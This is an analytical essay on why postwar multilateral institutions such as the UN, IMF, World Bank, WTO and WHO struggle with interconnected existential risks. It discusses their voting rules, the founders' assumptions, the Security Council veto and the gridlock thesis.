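# Why postwar multilateral institutions struggle with complex, interconnected existential risks

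## The postwar institutions and the risks they now face

Multilateral institutions are standing bodies or sets of rules through which three or more states cooperate. The best-known ones date from the years around the end of the Second World War. Governments agreed on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in 1944, the United Nations (UN) in 1945, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect in 1948. The founders had lived through two world wars and a depression, and they wanted to keep the peace, stabilise currencies, reopen trade and fight disease. Scholars and diplomats now disagree about whether these institutions can cope with dangers that might kill a large part of humanity or permanently end civilisation, and many think they can't.

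### Who decides, and by what rule

Article 1 of the United Nations Charter lists peace first among the UN's purposes, ahead of friendly relations between nations and cooperation on economic, social and humanitarian problems. Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, and important questions need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. The Assembly controls the UN's budget, but on most other matters it can only make recommendations.

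All UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the Council can order sanctions or, if those fall short, military action. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects ten others for two-year terms. Any decision that goes beyond procedure needs nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members, so one permanent member can block a resolution that the other fourteen members support. Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin settled this veto rule at Yalta in February 1945, according to a United Nations history.

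Delegates at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, adopted the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944) on 22 July of that year. The Fund's job was to keep exchange rates stable, stop countries from devaluing their currencies against one another, and lend temporarily to members in balance-of-payments trouble. The same conference created the World Bank, whose mission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), is to finance economic development in low- and middle-income countries.

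In both bodies, votes follow economic weight. Under the Fund's original rules, each member had 250 votes, plus one more for every $100,000 of its quota, the sum it had to pay in. The United States, with a quota of $2,750 million, therefore had 27,750 votes, while Panama, with a quota of $500,000, had 255.

Voting power in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) remains very unequal. In April 2026 the United States had 16.05% of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm, according to the bank's *United States* page, while Afghanistan has 0.05%, according to its *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reports that the American share at the IMF is 16.5%. The IMF's largest decisions, such as a change in quotas, need 85% of the voting power. All the other members together have 83.5%, so the United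 States can block these decisions alone.

GATT began as a contract among 23 countries. Its central rule required any signatory that cut a tariff for one trading partner to give the same cut to all the others. It had no organisation behind it at first, but it came to serve as one in practice until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995 (*General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a WTO guide to the treaty). On paper, each country had one vote and decisions needed a majority, or two-thirds for waivers (*Joint Action by the Contracting Parties*, a summary of the relevant article).

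Over time, GATT's members came to decide by consensus, and the WTO kept the practice. The Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO’s consensus-based decision-making process work?* defines consensus as no member present formally objecting. Members can legally vote if consensus fails, but they rarely do. In an introduction to the organisation, the WTO acknowledges that agreement among some 150 governments can be difficult, but argues that consensus makes the results easier for members to accept.

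The WHO has the broadest purpose of the postwar institutions. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) sets its objective as the highest possible level of health for all peoples and gives it the job of directing and coordinating international health work. Each member has one vote in its governing body, the World Health Assembly. The Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty binds only the members that accept it through their domestic procedures. On a short list of technical matters, including quarantine and the international spread of disease, the Assembly can issue regulations that bind every member except those that opt out by the deadline. Otherwise, it can only make recommendations. Even in an emergency, the WHO may give aid only if the government concerned requests or accepts it.

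These rules involve a trade-off. Where every state counts equally, as in the General Assembly, most decisions are only advisory. Where decisions bind states or move large sums of money, a few strong states, or just one, can block them. The WTO combines equal standing with binding rules, but any member can block a decision. The WHO's regulations come closest to avoiding the trade-off, but unwilling governments can opt out.

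### Existential and global catastrophic risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An engineered virus capable of killing everyone is one example. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, and existential risks are the most severe of these. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

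Both terms have unclear boundaries. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. COVID-19 falls far short of that, but it meets a looser definition based on serious damage to well-being, which *Governing Complexity* (Kreienkamp and Pegram, 2020) takes from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys rival definitions of existential catastrophe and finds it unclear what the concept means, including whether lost potential or lost expected value should define it. Rhodes and Kemp would count even a global collapse as a possible lower bound for existential catastrophe, because nobody knows how one would unfold in a world full of weapons of mass destruction.

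The choice of threshold matters less than one might expect for judging institutions, because none has yet faced an existential catastrophe. The evidence about how they would perform comes from smaller events, such as wars, financial crises, pandemics and the warming so far, so any conclusion about the worst cases is an extrapolation.

Lists of existential risks vary, but nuclear war, pandemics, climate and ecological breakdown, and advanced AI appear repeatedly. Rhodes and Kemp's list includes asteroid strikes, super-volcanic eruptions, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it), and a category for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

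The postwar institutions cover these four risks unevenly. The UN has dealt with nuclear weapons from the start. The WHO is responsible for natural pandemics, while separate treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. The 1940s settlement did not address climate change, which governments have dealt with since the 1990s through treaties negotiated under the UN. According to Rhodes and Kemp's mapping, some ecological dangers, such as nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, have little or no international governance.

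Advanced AI is the newest of the four. In a survey first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp found no international law that dealt directly with developing what they call high-level machine intelligence. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, worry about cascades, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others linked to it, and they point to the growing ties between AI and critical infrastructure. No single body is responsible for overseeing all four risks, and Rhodes and Kemp found none with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

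### The argument that the institutions no longer fit

Falk and Lopez-Claros (2024), in *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks in the 21st Century*, call the framework of 1945 "no longer fit for purpose", for all its achievements. Hassane Cissé, a former deputy general counsel of the World Bank, brings a similar charge in *Global Governance at a Crossroads* (2025). Such writers differ a good deal in the details, but their reasoning has a common shape:

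1. The postwar institutions rest on certain assumptions about states and about problems.
2. Today's gravest risks break those assumptions.
3. The institutions cannot change fast enough to close the gap.
4. So the institutions struggle with these risks.

The first premise combines two separate complaints. Kreienkamp and Pegram argue that the founders designed the institutions for problems that experts could break into parts and solve one at a time, and that many of today's risks cannot be divided this way. Cissé objects mainly to the distribution of power, which still reflects economic, military and political strength in 1945, when European states ruled most of Africa. Resolving one complaint would not resolve the other. Permanent African seats would make the Security Council fairer, for example, but would not make climate change any easier to divide into parts.

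The second premise fits some risks better than others. Kreienkamp and Pegram themselves class nuclear war as relatively low in complexity, because it depends on a limited number of decision-makers. It is also the risk closest to great-power war, the danger the Charter's drafters had in mind. Yet Falk and Lopez-Claros judge that global governance has failed to deal with the nuclear threat for some eighty years, and they see nonproliferation, strategic stability and the taboo against using nuclear weapons all eroding. If they are right, the mismatch between old institutions and new kinds of problem cannot fully explain why those institutions struggle.

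Voting shares at the IMF and the World Bank offer a measurable example of the third premise. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, but its voting share has not kept pace. Members agreed on the last realignment of IMF quota shares in 2010, and it took effect only in 2016. This is good evidence that change is slow, but weaker evidence that the institutions *cannot* change faster, because some members have reasons to prefer the delay. GlobalCapital notes that the United States, for example, would reportedly lose its veto if the IMF applied its 2010 formula again.

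The rival view is that the institutions are adequately designed but governments lack the will to use them. The United Nations' *Multilateral System* page says in a photo caption that the system is "only as effective as Member States' commitment to it".

### Three meanings of "struggle"

Both sides say that the institutions struggle, but this can mean at least three different things: governments fail to reach an agreement, they reach one but don't comply with it, or they comply but it has no effect. These failures have different causes. A veto or a consensus rule may explain why governments never reached an agreement, but it cannot by itself explain why a treaty they signed and obeyed changed so little.

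Failure to agree is the most visible of these. Cissé points to the wars in Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Gaza, where permanent members of the Security Council have used the veto to stall action. A less visible case is lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already gave governments a forum and a procedure for adding new types of weapon. But the talks had produced nothing when Rhodes and Kemp surveyed them, and the great powers had shown little interest. The problem seems to be more a lack of political will than a lack of suitable procedures.

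In other cases, governments reach an agreement and some then break it. Every UN member has promised not to use force against the territory of other states, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret programme. At the time of Rhodes and Kemp's survey, the convention had a support unit of three people, while the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million. The convention also has no inspection system. Governments tried to negotiate one but gave up in the early 2000s, and without inspections nobody can be confident about who is complying.

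A treaty's failure is harder to spot when its members comply with it. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries took on targets for their greenhouse gas emissions. Those that stayed in the treaty broadly met their targets for 2008 to 2012, some by buying credits from abroad, but world emissions kept rising. Kreienkamp and Pegram conclude that Kyoto did little to halt global warming, and they blame a top-down method that they consider unsuited to a complex problem. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the United States never ratified the protocol and China had no target under it.

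## What the founders assumed about states and problems

Kreienkamp and Pegram trace the method they blame for Kyoto to the 1940s and to the founders' assumptions about how problems work. The founders never set out these assumptions in one place, so the evidence for them is scattered across the rules they adopted and their speeches.

### Five assumptions in the founding texts

The founders treated states as the actors that matter. The preamble of the United Nations Charter opens with "We the peoples", but it closes with governments agreeing to set up the organisation. Under Article 4 only states can join, and under Article 2 the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state" unless the Security Council is enforcing the peace. Article 71 merely allows the UN's Economic and Social Council to consult non-governmental organisations. The founders had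 another model in the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, where delegates of employers and workers vote alongside governments. The founders' assumption looks weaker now than it did in 1945. *Governing in Complexity* (Schmidtke, Hofmann and Parízek, 2026) describes private actors and informal forums shaping the rules alongside formal organisations in almost every major policy area.

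The founders also expected to divide the world's problems by subject. Article 57 of the Charter leaves most work on economics, education, culture and health to specialised agencies, each with its own treaty. The Economic and Social Council is responsible for coordinating the agencies. It can consult them and make recommendations, but can't give them orders.

The founders expected experts within each subject to find the causes of trouble and prescribe the remedy. The *Inaugural address* (1944) by Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary who presided at Bretton Woods, illustrates this approach. American officials had started studying the currency problem in 1941, and experts from other countries soon joined them. By 1944 these technicians agreed that governments could prevent monetary collapse if they planned early and together, and that they needed a permanent institution to do it. Governments,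 rather than the experts, would still decide whether to accept what the conference produced.

The founders expected states to accept because each stood to gain. Morgenthau asked the delegates to keep two "axioms" in mind. The first was that prosperity has no fixed limits, so a country doesn't lose customers when its neighbours get richer. Before the war, for example, the United States sold about 20% of its exports to the 47 million people of the United Kingdom and less than 3% to the 450 million people of China, a difference of more than sixty times per person. The second was that prosperity is indivisible, because poverty anywhere weakens richer economies.

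Three weeks later, in his *Closing address* (1944), Morgenthau told the delegates that international cooperation was the only real safeguard of national interests. As proof of the new spirit of cooperation, he announced that the Soviet Union had raised its World Bank subscription that evening from $900 million to $1.2 billion. It ultimately joined neither the Bank nor the Fund. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, whom Kreienkamp and Pegram cite, finds the same optimism in the WHO. In his view, its design rests on the mistaken belief that the major powers sincerely share a goal in global health and only need help coordinating.

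Finally, the founders assumed that the main danger was deliberate aggression by a state. The first purpose in the United Nations Charter includes "the suppression of acts of aggression", and the Security Council's sanctions, blockades and troops suit that purpose. Article 45 requires members to keep air-force contingents ready for urgent action. If these measures work at all, they work on an opponent that can weigh the consequences and back down.

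The Charter does leave some room for other dangers. Article 39 lets the Security Council act on "any threat to the peace", and in 2014 the Council used that phrase for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Article 14 lets the General Assembly recommend measures for harmful situations "regardless of origin". But the Assembly's recommendations are not binding, and Council measures such as blockades don't work against a virus.

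### Functionalism, embedded liberalism and bureaucracy

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist, made the best-known case for dividing international work by subject. In his theory, called functionalism, he argued that governments should start from a practical need they share and create an agency with just enough authority to meet it. Shipping, railways, air transport and fisheries were obvious candidates for such agencies.

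Mitrany reached this view by rejecting two alternatives, as Rosenboim recounts in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (2013). One was the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which relied on legal pacts. Mitrany thought these were bound to fail because states cared more about their immediate interests than about enforcing them. The other was a world or regional federation, which many British and American intellectuals favoured at the time. Mitrany expected a federation to reproduce the faults of the state on a larger scale. He thought agencies with narrow tasks would avoid both problems, since governments could accept them without first settling their political differences. He hoped that a network of such agencies would eventually "make frontiers meaningless".

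Mitrany published these ideas in 1943 in the pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (Anderson, 1998), the people who worked on the Charter took them into account, especially when they provided for the specialised agencies. Mitrany deserves only part of the credit for the arrangement, because governments had already set up an international telegraph union in 1865 and a postal union in 1874, and his theory partly described this existing practice. The Charter is also a grand constitution, and Mitrany was wary of those.

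The economic institutions reflect a different idea, which the political scientist John Ruggie later named "embedded liberalism". *International regimes, transactions, and change* (Ruggie, 1982) starts from the gold standard. Before 1914, a country that ran a deficit with the rest of the world lost gold. Credit then shrank, and prices and incomes fell until its payments balanced again. Governments could put the value of the currency ahead of jobs, and did, because few people expected anything else of them. After the First World War, those expectations changed and governments began to protect employment at home. In the 1930s, many did so with import quotas, exchange controls and devaluations that pushed the damage onto other countries.

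The 1940s settlement was a compromise between these two systems. Countries would trade openly under common rules, but each government could still manage its own economy and shield its people from the consequences. Ruggie (2002) later restated it as a bargain in which societies accepted the disruption from open markets and domestic policy softened its effects.

The IMF's rules put this into practice through what Ruggie, borrowing a phrase from the economist Richard Cooper, calls a "double screen" between a country's balance of payments and its domestic economy:

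- A country with a temporary deficit could borrow from the Fund, so it didn't have to balance its payments by cutting incomes and jobs.
- A country with a deeper imbalance could change its exchange rate. The Fund had to agree, but it couldn't object to a change of less than 10%, and it couldn't refuse because the country's social policies had caused the problem.

Governments could also restrict movements of capital across their borders.

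Embedded liberalism depended on separating the domestic economy, which each government ran for itself, from the international one, which governments ran together. In *Breaking the Cycle of Gridlock*, Hale and Held call this compromise a cornerstone of the postwar order but think it now looks "threadbare". They add that it mostly protected people in rich countries. Much of the global South felt the "sharpest edges" of globalisation throughout, including the conditions that international lenders imposed.

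A third influence was the model of bureaucracy that the German sociologist Max Weber had described early in the century. In Weber's model, officials have fixed responsibilities, answer to a superior, apply written rules impersonally and owe their posts to their training. The UN's permanent staff, or secretariat, follows this pattern. Under the Charter, staff may not take instructions from any government, and the main criteria for hiring them are efficiency, competence and integrity. (Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore later argued that such staffs are more than neutral instruments of their member states.)

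Kreienkamp and Pegram see Weber's model of bureaucracy, with its defined roles, chains of command and legal hierarchies, in the postwar system as a whole. The model seems to fit each organisation internally but not the relations between them. A Weberian bureaucracy has somebody at the top, whereas the UN Secretary-General can't instruct the head of the IMF, and nobody else can instruct them both.

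### Did the founders see the world as a machine?

Kreienkamp and Pegram call the founders' outlook a "Newtonian-Cartesian paradigm". The term combines Newton's physics, in which the same cause reliably produces the same effect, with Descartes's advice to break every difficulty into parts. This outlook suits complicated problems, which have many parts whose relations are fixed and knowable. Their example is a jet engine, which anyone with enough training can understand, predict and control. The outlook doesn't suit complex problems, which arise from parts that interact and adapt, because studying those parts separately won't show how the whole will behave.

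Kreienkamp and Pegram offer thin support for this claim about what people thought in the 1940s. They rely on the political scientist Robert Geyer, who wrote in 2003 that the multilateral system took shape when this style of thinking was at its peak in the social sciences and among Western policymakers. Geyer is describing the intellectual climate, and showing what the delegates at Bretton Woods or San Francisco believed would require evidence from their papers and speeches.

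Some of those do fit the claim. The Charter's preamble promises to use "international machinery" for economic and social progress, and Morgenthau told the delegates at Bretton Woods that they had devised "machinery" for exchanging goods. He had earlier called exchange and investment "fixed and permanent problems", although he mainly meant that they would outlast the war. According to Ruggie, Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator on the Fund, applied in 1934 to study economic planning in Moscow. Rosenboim sees a close resemblance between Mitrany's faith in expertise and Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which sought to run businesses on rational principles, though Mitrany never mentioned Taylor.

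John Maynard Keynes, Britain's leading negotiator, is a partial counterexample to Kreienkamp and Pegram's view that neoclassical economics, with its interest in equilibrium, strongly influenced the architects. In a passage that Ruggie quotes, Keynes dismissed the idea of a "smoothly functioning automatic mechanism of adjustment" as a "doctrinaire delusion." He denied that economies balance themselves if left alone, but he still thought that competent people could balance them, and that confidence in management is a large part of what Kreienkamp and Pegram object to.

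Mitrany is harder to fit into Kreienkamp and Pegram's argument. He declined to list the agencies that the world would need, because nobody could know its future needs. He wanted institutions to grow gradually, and he argued that organising by function "provides for reform at every stage". Mitrany (1948), in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, even denied having a theory, writing "I represent an anxiety." Kreienkamp and Pegram's remedy is adaptive design, which means building a workable first version of an institution and revising it as evidence comes in. Mitrany, who did most to justify the specialised agencies, was recommending something very similar in the 1940s.

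Keeping the peace between states looks like a complex problem by Kreienkamp and Pegram's own definition, although they count it among the "primarily complicated" problems that the old institutions could handle. Rival states watch each other and adapt. In 1914, a local crisis became a world war within weeks as alliances and mobilisations set one another off. Keeping the peace was also the kind of problem that the founders most wanted to solve.

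The claim describes the institutions better than the people who designed them. The founders divided the work by subject and staffed it with specialists, but that doesn't mean they thought the world's problems were separate. What they said about the 1930s suggests that they didn't.

### The founders had watched failures spread

The founders had seen how one failure leads to another. In his opening speech, Morgenthau described currency disorders that spread from country to country and wrecked trade and investment. In his account, unemployment and misery followed, people turned to demagogues and dictators, and the result was fascism and then war. He compared the world economy to a fabric that weakens everywhere when one thread frays. Governments applied the same reasoning in Article 55 of the Charter, undertaking to promote employment, health and higher living standards because they thought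 peace depended on them.

The IMF's double screen was a practical response to this experience, and it resembled the way engineers design systems to stop one failure from causing others. It was meant to stop trouble in a country's foreign payments from causing unemployment at home, and to stop governments from responding to unemployment with measures that harmed their neighbours.

The founders also knew that no single agency could do the job. Morgenthau warned that the Fund would need many other measures alongside it, including some to remove trade barriers. Governments then negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization, which would have covered commodity markets, restrictive business practices and international investment as well as tariffs. The United States never ratified the charter. The narrower GATT survived, and Ruggie points out that much less of the world's commerce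 came under common rules as a result. At least one gap in the postwar system therefore came from American politics, not from a failure to see how problems connect.

This objection refutes the strong version of the first premise, that the founders thought problems were separate. It leaves a weaker version, that the founders understood linked failures, but mostly of a kind that diplomacy could interrupt. In the chain that Morgenthau described, much of the damage spread through government decisions to devalue, raise a tariff, restrict imports or go to war, so governments could break the chain by agreeing to decide differently. A new virus can spread, or an ice sheet melt, without any government deciding anything, and an agreement between governments makes no difference until it changes what happens on farms, in laboratories and at power stations.

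### Managing unequal power

The international relations scholar Andrew Hurrell raises a different objection, which Kreienkamp and Pegram themselves quote. He argues that multilateral institutions have always been about "managing power, especially unequal power", as well as solving well-understood collective action problems, in which everybody would gain from a joint effort but each has a reason to leave it to others.

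The Bretton Woods negotiations support his argument. Keynes wanted a fund that could create $25 billion to $30 billion in new credit and require creditor countries, as well as debtors, to correct their imbalances. The United States, the only major creditor, began with White's plan for $5 billion and eventually agreed to $8.8 billion, with strict limits on what each country could draw. Ruggie notes that Britain and other likely debtors would have preferred something larger and more flexible. The United States' wish to limit what it might have to pay explains the final figure better than any theory about the nature of currency crises.

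Colonies are a starker example, because the Charter's principle of "sovereign equality" applied only to states that were already sovereign. Under Article 73, states that ruled other peoples accepted a "sacred trust" to develop self-government, but the article set no deadline. The trusteeship system let the United Nations supervise some territories directly, but apart from the old League mandates and land taken from the defeated powers, it covered only colonies that the ruling state volunteered. Cissé observes that most African countries were absent when governments created the Security Council and the Bretton Woods institutions.

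If Hurrell is right, some of the supposed design faults were advantages that states bargained for. A better theory of complex systems might help people correct mistakes, but it won't make states give up those advantages. Both explanations can be true of the same institution. They can be told apart when the strongest members want an institution to succeed and it fails anyway, or when it has a suitable design and those members refuse to use it.

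### Why the great powers got a veto

The veto is the most obvious case of unequal power in the Charter. It was also a safeguard against a global catastrophe.

The League of Nations' Council generally needed unanimity to make decisions, so almost any member could block them. This veto didn't keep the great powers in the League. The United States never joined, Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933, and Italy followed in 1937. The UN's founders took the veto away from ordinary members and kept it for the five states whose absence or hostility could ruin the organisation.

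Smaller countries disliked this and pressed the great powers to explain it. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from Australia's delegates at San Francisco, reported that New Zealand had called the meaning of the Yalta formula "far from clear" and asked the four sponsoring governments which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain's delegate, Alexander Cadogan, replied, giving his personal opinion that the veto could not stop the Council from investigating a dispute.

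A subcommittee then put specific questions to the four sponsors, as the Official News Service's *Voting Procedure* reported in June 1945. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China answered with a joint statement, which the United Nations later reprinted in its record of practice under Article 27. They argued that the permanent members would carry the main responsibility for keeping the peace and could not be expected to carry out a decision they had opposed on so serious a matter. They also rejected Cadogan's reading, arguing that even an investigation might begin a chain of events that ended with the Council having to use force, so the veto had to apply from the start.

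Without the veto, a majority of the Council could order military action against the Soviet Union or the United States. Members would then either ignore the order, and the Council would lose its authority, or obey it and start a world war. The veto rules out both outcomes but leaves the Council powerless against the most dangerous aggressors, a limit the drafters knowingly accepted. Under Article 27, a permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but it keeps its veto over sanctions and force.

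Governments signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, twenty days before the first nuclear test. Most delegates did not know that such a weapon was coming, and it made the war they feared far more dangerous. Deadlock in the Security Council is sometimes an intended result of its design, and anyone who wants to abolish the veto to speed up action on other risks has to consider how that would affect the risk of nuclear war.

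It is hard to say how much protection the veto has given. The permanent members have not fought a general war with one another since 1945, but nuclear deterrence may explain that better. The Korean War partly supports the founders' fears. In 1950 the Council backed military action in Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and the government in Beijing had no seat. Within months, Chinese troops were fighting an American-led force that flew the UN flag.

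But the need to avoid such a war doesn't justify everything the veto covers. The veto also lets one permanent member keep a new state out of the UN or block a resolution about an epidemic, though neither involves attacking a great power. At San Francisco, Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes while keeping it for the use of force, and lost the vote. The great powers could insist on the wider veto because there would be no organisation without them. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the smaller states to show them what they would be doing if they rejected the veto.

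## Interdependence: how successful cooperation made agreement harder

The great powers could insist on their terms in 1945 partly because there were so few of them. *Gridlock* (Hale, Held and Young, 2013) argues that the postwar institutions ended this advantage by working well. Peace and open markets helped other countries grow rich and tied their economies together, and both changes made later agreements harder to reach. The book calls the result gridlock, a stalling of multilateral cooperation caused partly by its earlier success. Kreienkamp and Pegram think the founders misread the nature of problems, whereas *Gridlock* argues that the founders' design suited 1945 well enough but the world then changed, partly because of that design.

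### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the standard account of interdependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They defined it by "reciprocal effects among countries or among actors in different countries", and counted only effects that carry a significant cost. A country that imports perfume is connected to the country that makes it, but could easily go without. A country that imports all its oil depends on the seller, and if the seller needs the money as badly as the buyer needs the oil, the two are interdependent.

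Keohane and Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts a country before its government has adjusted its policies. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil are about equally sensitive to a jump in the oil price. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the government has done what it can. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state in the Pacific, is extremely vulnerable to greenhouse gas emissions from China and elsewhere, because cutting its own emissions would not noticeably slow sea-level rise.

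The less vulnerable side usually has more bargaining power, and it need not be a great power. Once rich countries came to care about rainforests, Malaysia and other tropical countries could block global rules on deforestation. As interdependence spreads to more issues, more countries gain this kind of leverage on at least one of them.

### How agreements led to more agreements

Hale and colleagues describe a loop they call self-reinforcing interdependence. It began when governments agreed to lower barriers to trade and investment. American leaders wanted closer economic ties, and at his 1949 inauguration Harry Truman linked trade to peace, as Morgenthau had.

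Firms then expanded across the borders that governments had opened. In the early 1950s, the vast majority of General Motors' employees worked in the United States. By about 2008, 150,000 of its 250,000 workers were in other countries. Annual foreign direct investment, the money firms put into factories and businesses abroad, rose from about $13 billion in 1970 to $1.5 trillion in 2011. It grew more than a hundredfold, while the world economy grew about twentyfold. A firm can't easily bring a foreign factory home, so it has a lasting reason to lobby for open borders.

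The new links also spread risks between countries. Poor hygiene on a chicken farm in Vietnam could now endanger a child in London. Governments had more reasons to coordinate, and a standing institution made that easier, since 193 countries negotiating in pairs would need 18,528 separate sets of talks. Further agreements opened borders wider, which created more links and more shared risks.

Hale and colleagues accept that capitalism and new technology also drove this process. But they argue that in a world of wars and closed markets, firms would have had little reason to build worldwide supply chains, even with computers and cheap communications. This is plausible but hard to test, because there is no postwar world without the institutions to compare ours with.

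They also offer a sign that the loop has slowed. Governments registered 406 new multilateral treaties with the UN between 1990 and 2000, but 262 in the following decade. The fall could be due to gridlock, or to governments having already covered the obvious subjects.

### Four obstacles

According to Hale and colleagues, the loop eventually produced four obstacles to further agreement. The first is that more powers now have to consent, and they have less in common. The leading economies of 1960 were the United States, Japan and the future members of the European Union, and average income in the richest was a little over twice that in the poorest. By 2010 the group also included China, India and Brazil, and average income in Japan was about fifty times that in India.

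Countries this different have different interests. In talks on medicines, Western governments defend their drug companies' patents, South Africa asks for looser rules to treat widespread disease, and India and Brazil have firms that make cheap generic copies. In talks on plants, the developing countries demand strict protection instead, because they accuse foreign companies of copying compounds from their native species.

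The problems have also become harder because they reach further into each country's domestic affairs. For decades, trade negotiators mainly bargained over tariffs on manufactured goods, which affected jobs, profits and prices. Once tariffs were low, firms found that differences in safety and environmental standards were the main barrier to trade. For example, farmers in the Americas widely grow genetically modified crops, while European regulators worry about the crops' effects on health and wildlife. A negotiator who wants common rules must now ask one side to change its attitude to risk.

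The third obstacle is institutional inertia. Countries that the old rules favour can use those rules to block reform, as the permanent members of the Security Council can. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper adds that influence is hard to redistribute because one country's gain is typically another's loss.

Governments that can't reform an old body often set up a new one beside it, which leads to the fourth obstacle, fragmentation. Governments had negotiated nearly 700 environmental agreements by 2012. With so many forums, a government can choose the one whose rules suit it best, and leaders can point to activity in several small bodies while the main problem goes unsolved.

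### The arithmetic of unanimity

When a text needs every government's consent, adding governments makes agreement less likely. If each government accepts the text with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* accept is *pⁿ*. The UN had 51 founding members and has 193 today.

| Chance that each government accepts | Chance that all 51 accept | Chance that all 193 accept |
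|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.00005 |

Even when each government is almost certain to agree, the larger membership changes overall agreement from likely to unlikely. But disagreement can matter as much as the number of governments. If only five powers have to consent and each accepts with probability 0.9, the chance of agreement is 0.59, about the same as for 51 governments at 0.99. This fits Hale and colleagues' view that diverging interests are probably a bigger obstacle than the number of states.

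Unlike in this model, many real decisions don't need unanimity. If all 193 members of the General Assembly voted and each accepted with probability 0.75, an important resolution would get the two-thirds majority it needs more than 99% of the time. The WTO's consensus rule is closer to the model, but a government that dislikes a text may keep quiet rather than block it alone.

Governments also decide in groups. The European Union negotiates on trade for all its members, and developing countries often agree on a common position. If the 193 states formed ten blocs, each accepting with probability 0.99, the chance of unanimity would rise to 0.90. But blocs can also make agreement harder, because dozens of governments may refuse together.

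Above all, negotiators can change the text. A few countries often work out a deal among themselves before taking it to the full meeting. Negotiators can also link subjects, so that a country that would otherwise never open its rice market does so in return for better access for its car exports. In 2015 nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change by consensus, but only after letting each country set its own target for emissions. Governments can often reach unanimity by asking less of one another, a drawback the calculation leaves out.

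### Backlash

In 2018 Hale and Held added a second loop, in which governments fail to manage some consequence of globalisation and people suffer. Some of those people turn to nationalist or populist leaders who promise to take back control. Those leaders weaken international cooperation, which makes the next problem harder to manage.

Hale and Held's main example is the 2008 financial crisis, and they cite research that finds a strong historical correlation between financial crises and right-wing populism. They also argue that failure in one area can cause a backlash in another. Governments failed to end the wars in the Middle East, millions of refugees fled, and parties hostile to immigration gained support in Europe.

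American policy since then fits the last part of the loop. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation and treaty the United States had joined, with a view to leaving those that no longer served its interests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The first part of the loop is less certain. Some of the workers who turned against globalisation had lost their jobs to competition that trade agreements were meant to create. China's entry into the WTO in 2001, for example, was a success for the negotiators. Under the embedded liberalism of the 1940s, national governments were responsible for protecting such workers, and a better-designed WTO would not have protected them.

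### Seven ways out

Hale and Held also qualified the original argument. They still think gridlock is widespread, but "not omnipresent or determinative". With eleven other researchers, they identified seven ways in which cooperation can still advance:

- Major powers act because a crisis threatens their core interests, as they did over Ebola in West Africa.
- An international institution has enough independence from its members to keep working and adapt.
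- Experts run a technical subject that attracts little political conflict.
- Many different organisations pursue one common goal.
- International rules strengthen groups inside a country that favour cooperation.
- Campaigners join forces with sympathetic governments, as they did to ban landmines.
- Leaders respond to deadlock with new ideas.

The WTO's dispute system, whose independence Hale and Held admired, has since broken down. When WTO members could not agree on new rules, the system continued to settle cases, including some that the existing rules did not clearly cover, and governments usually complied. This independence helped provoke the United States, which objected that the judges were exceeding their powers. It blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, and that body has been unable to function since 2019 (Morse 2025, *Information Fragmentation and Global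 Governance in Hard Times*). Governments brought 92 disputes from 2015 to 2019, about 18 a year, but only 28 from 2020 to 2023, or 7 a year.

The Paris Agreement is a more encouraging example. Governments set their own targets and are supposed to strengthen them over time, while cities and businesses work towards the same global goal. Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, used statistical models to compare countries' targets with the earlier targets of their economic and political partners. Countries offered stronger new targets at the Glasgow climate summit in 2021 if their closest political partners had submitted strong ones under the Paris Agreement. This suggests that governments respond to one another's pledges, although political allies may also have had shared reasons for raising their targets. Stronger pledges also do not in themselves cut emissions.

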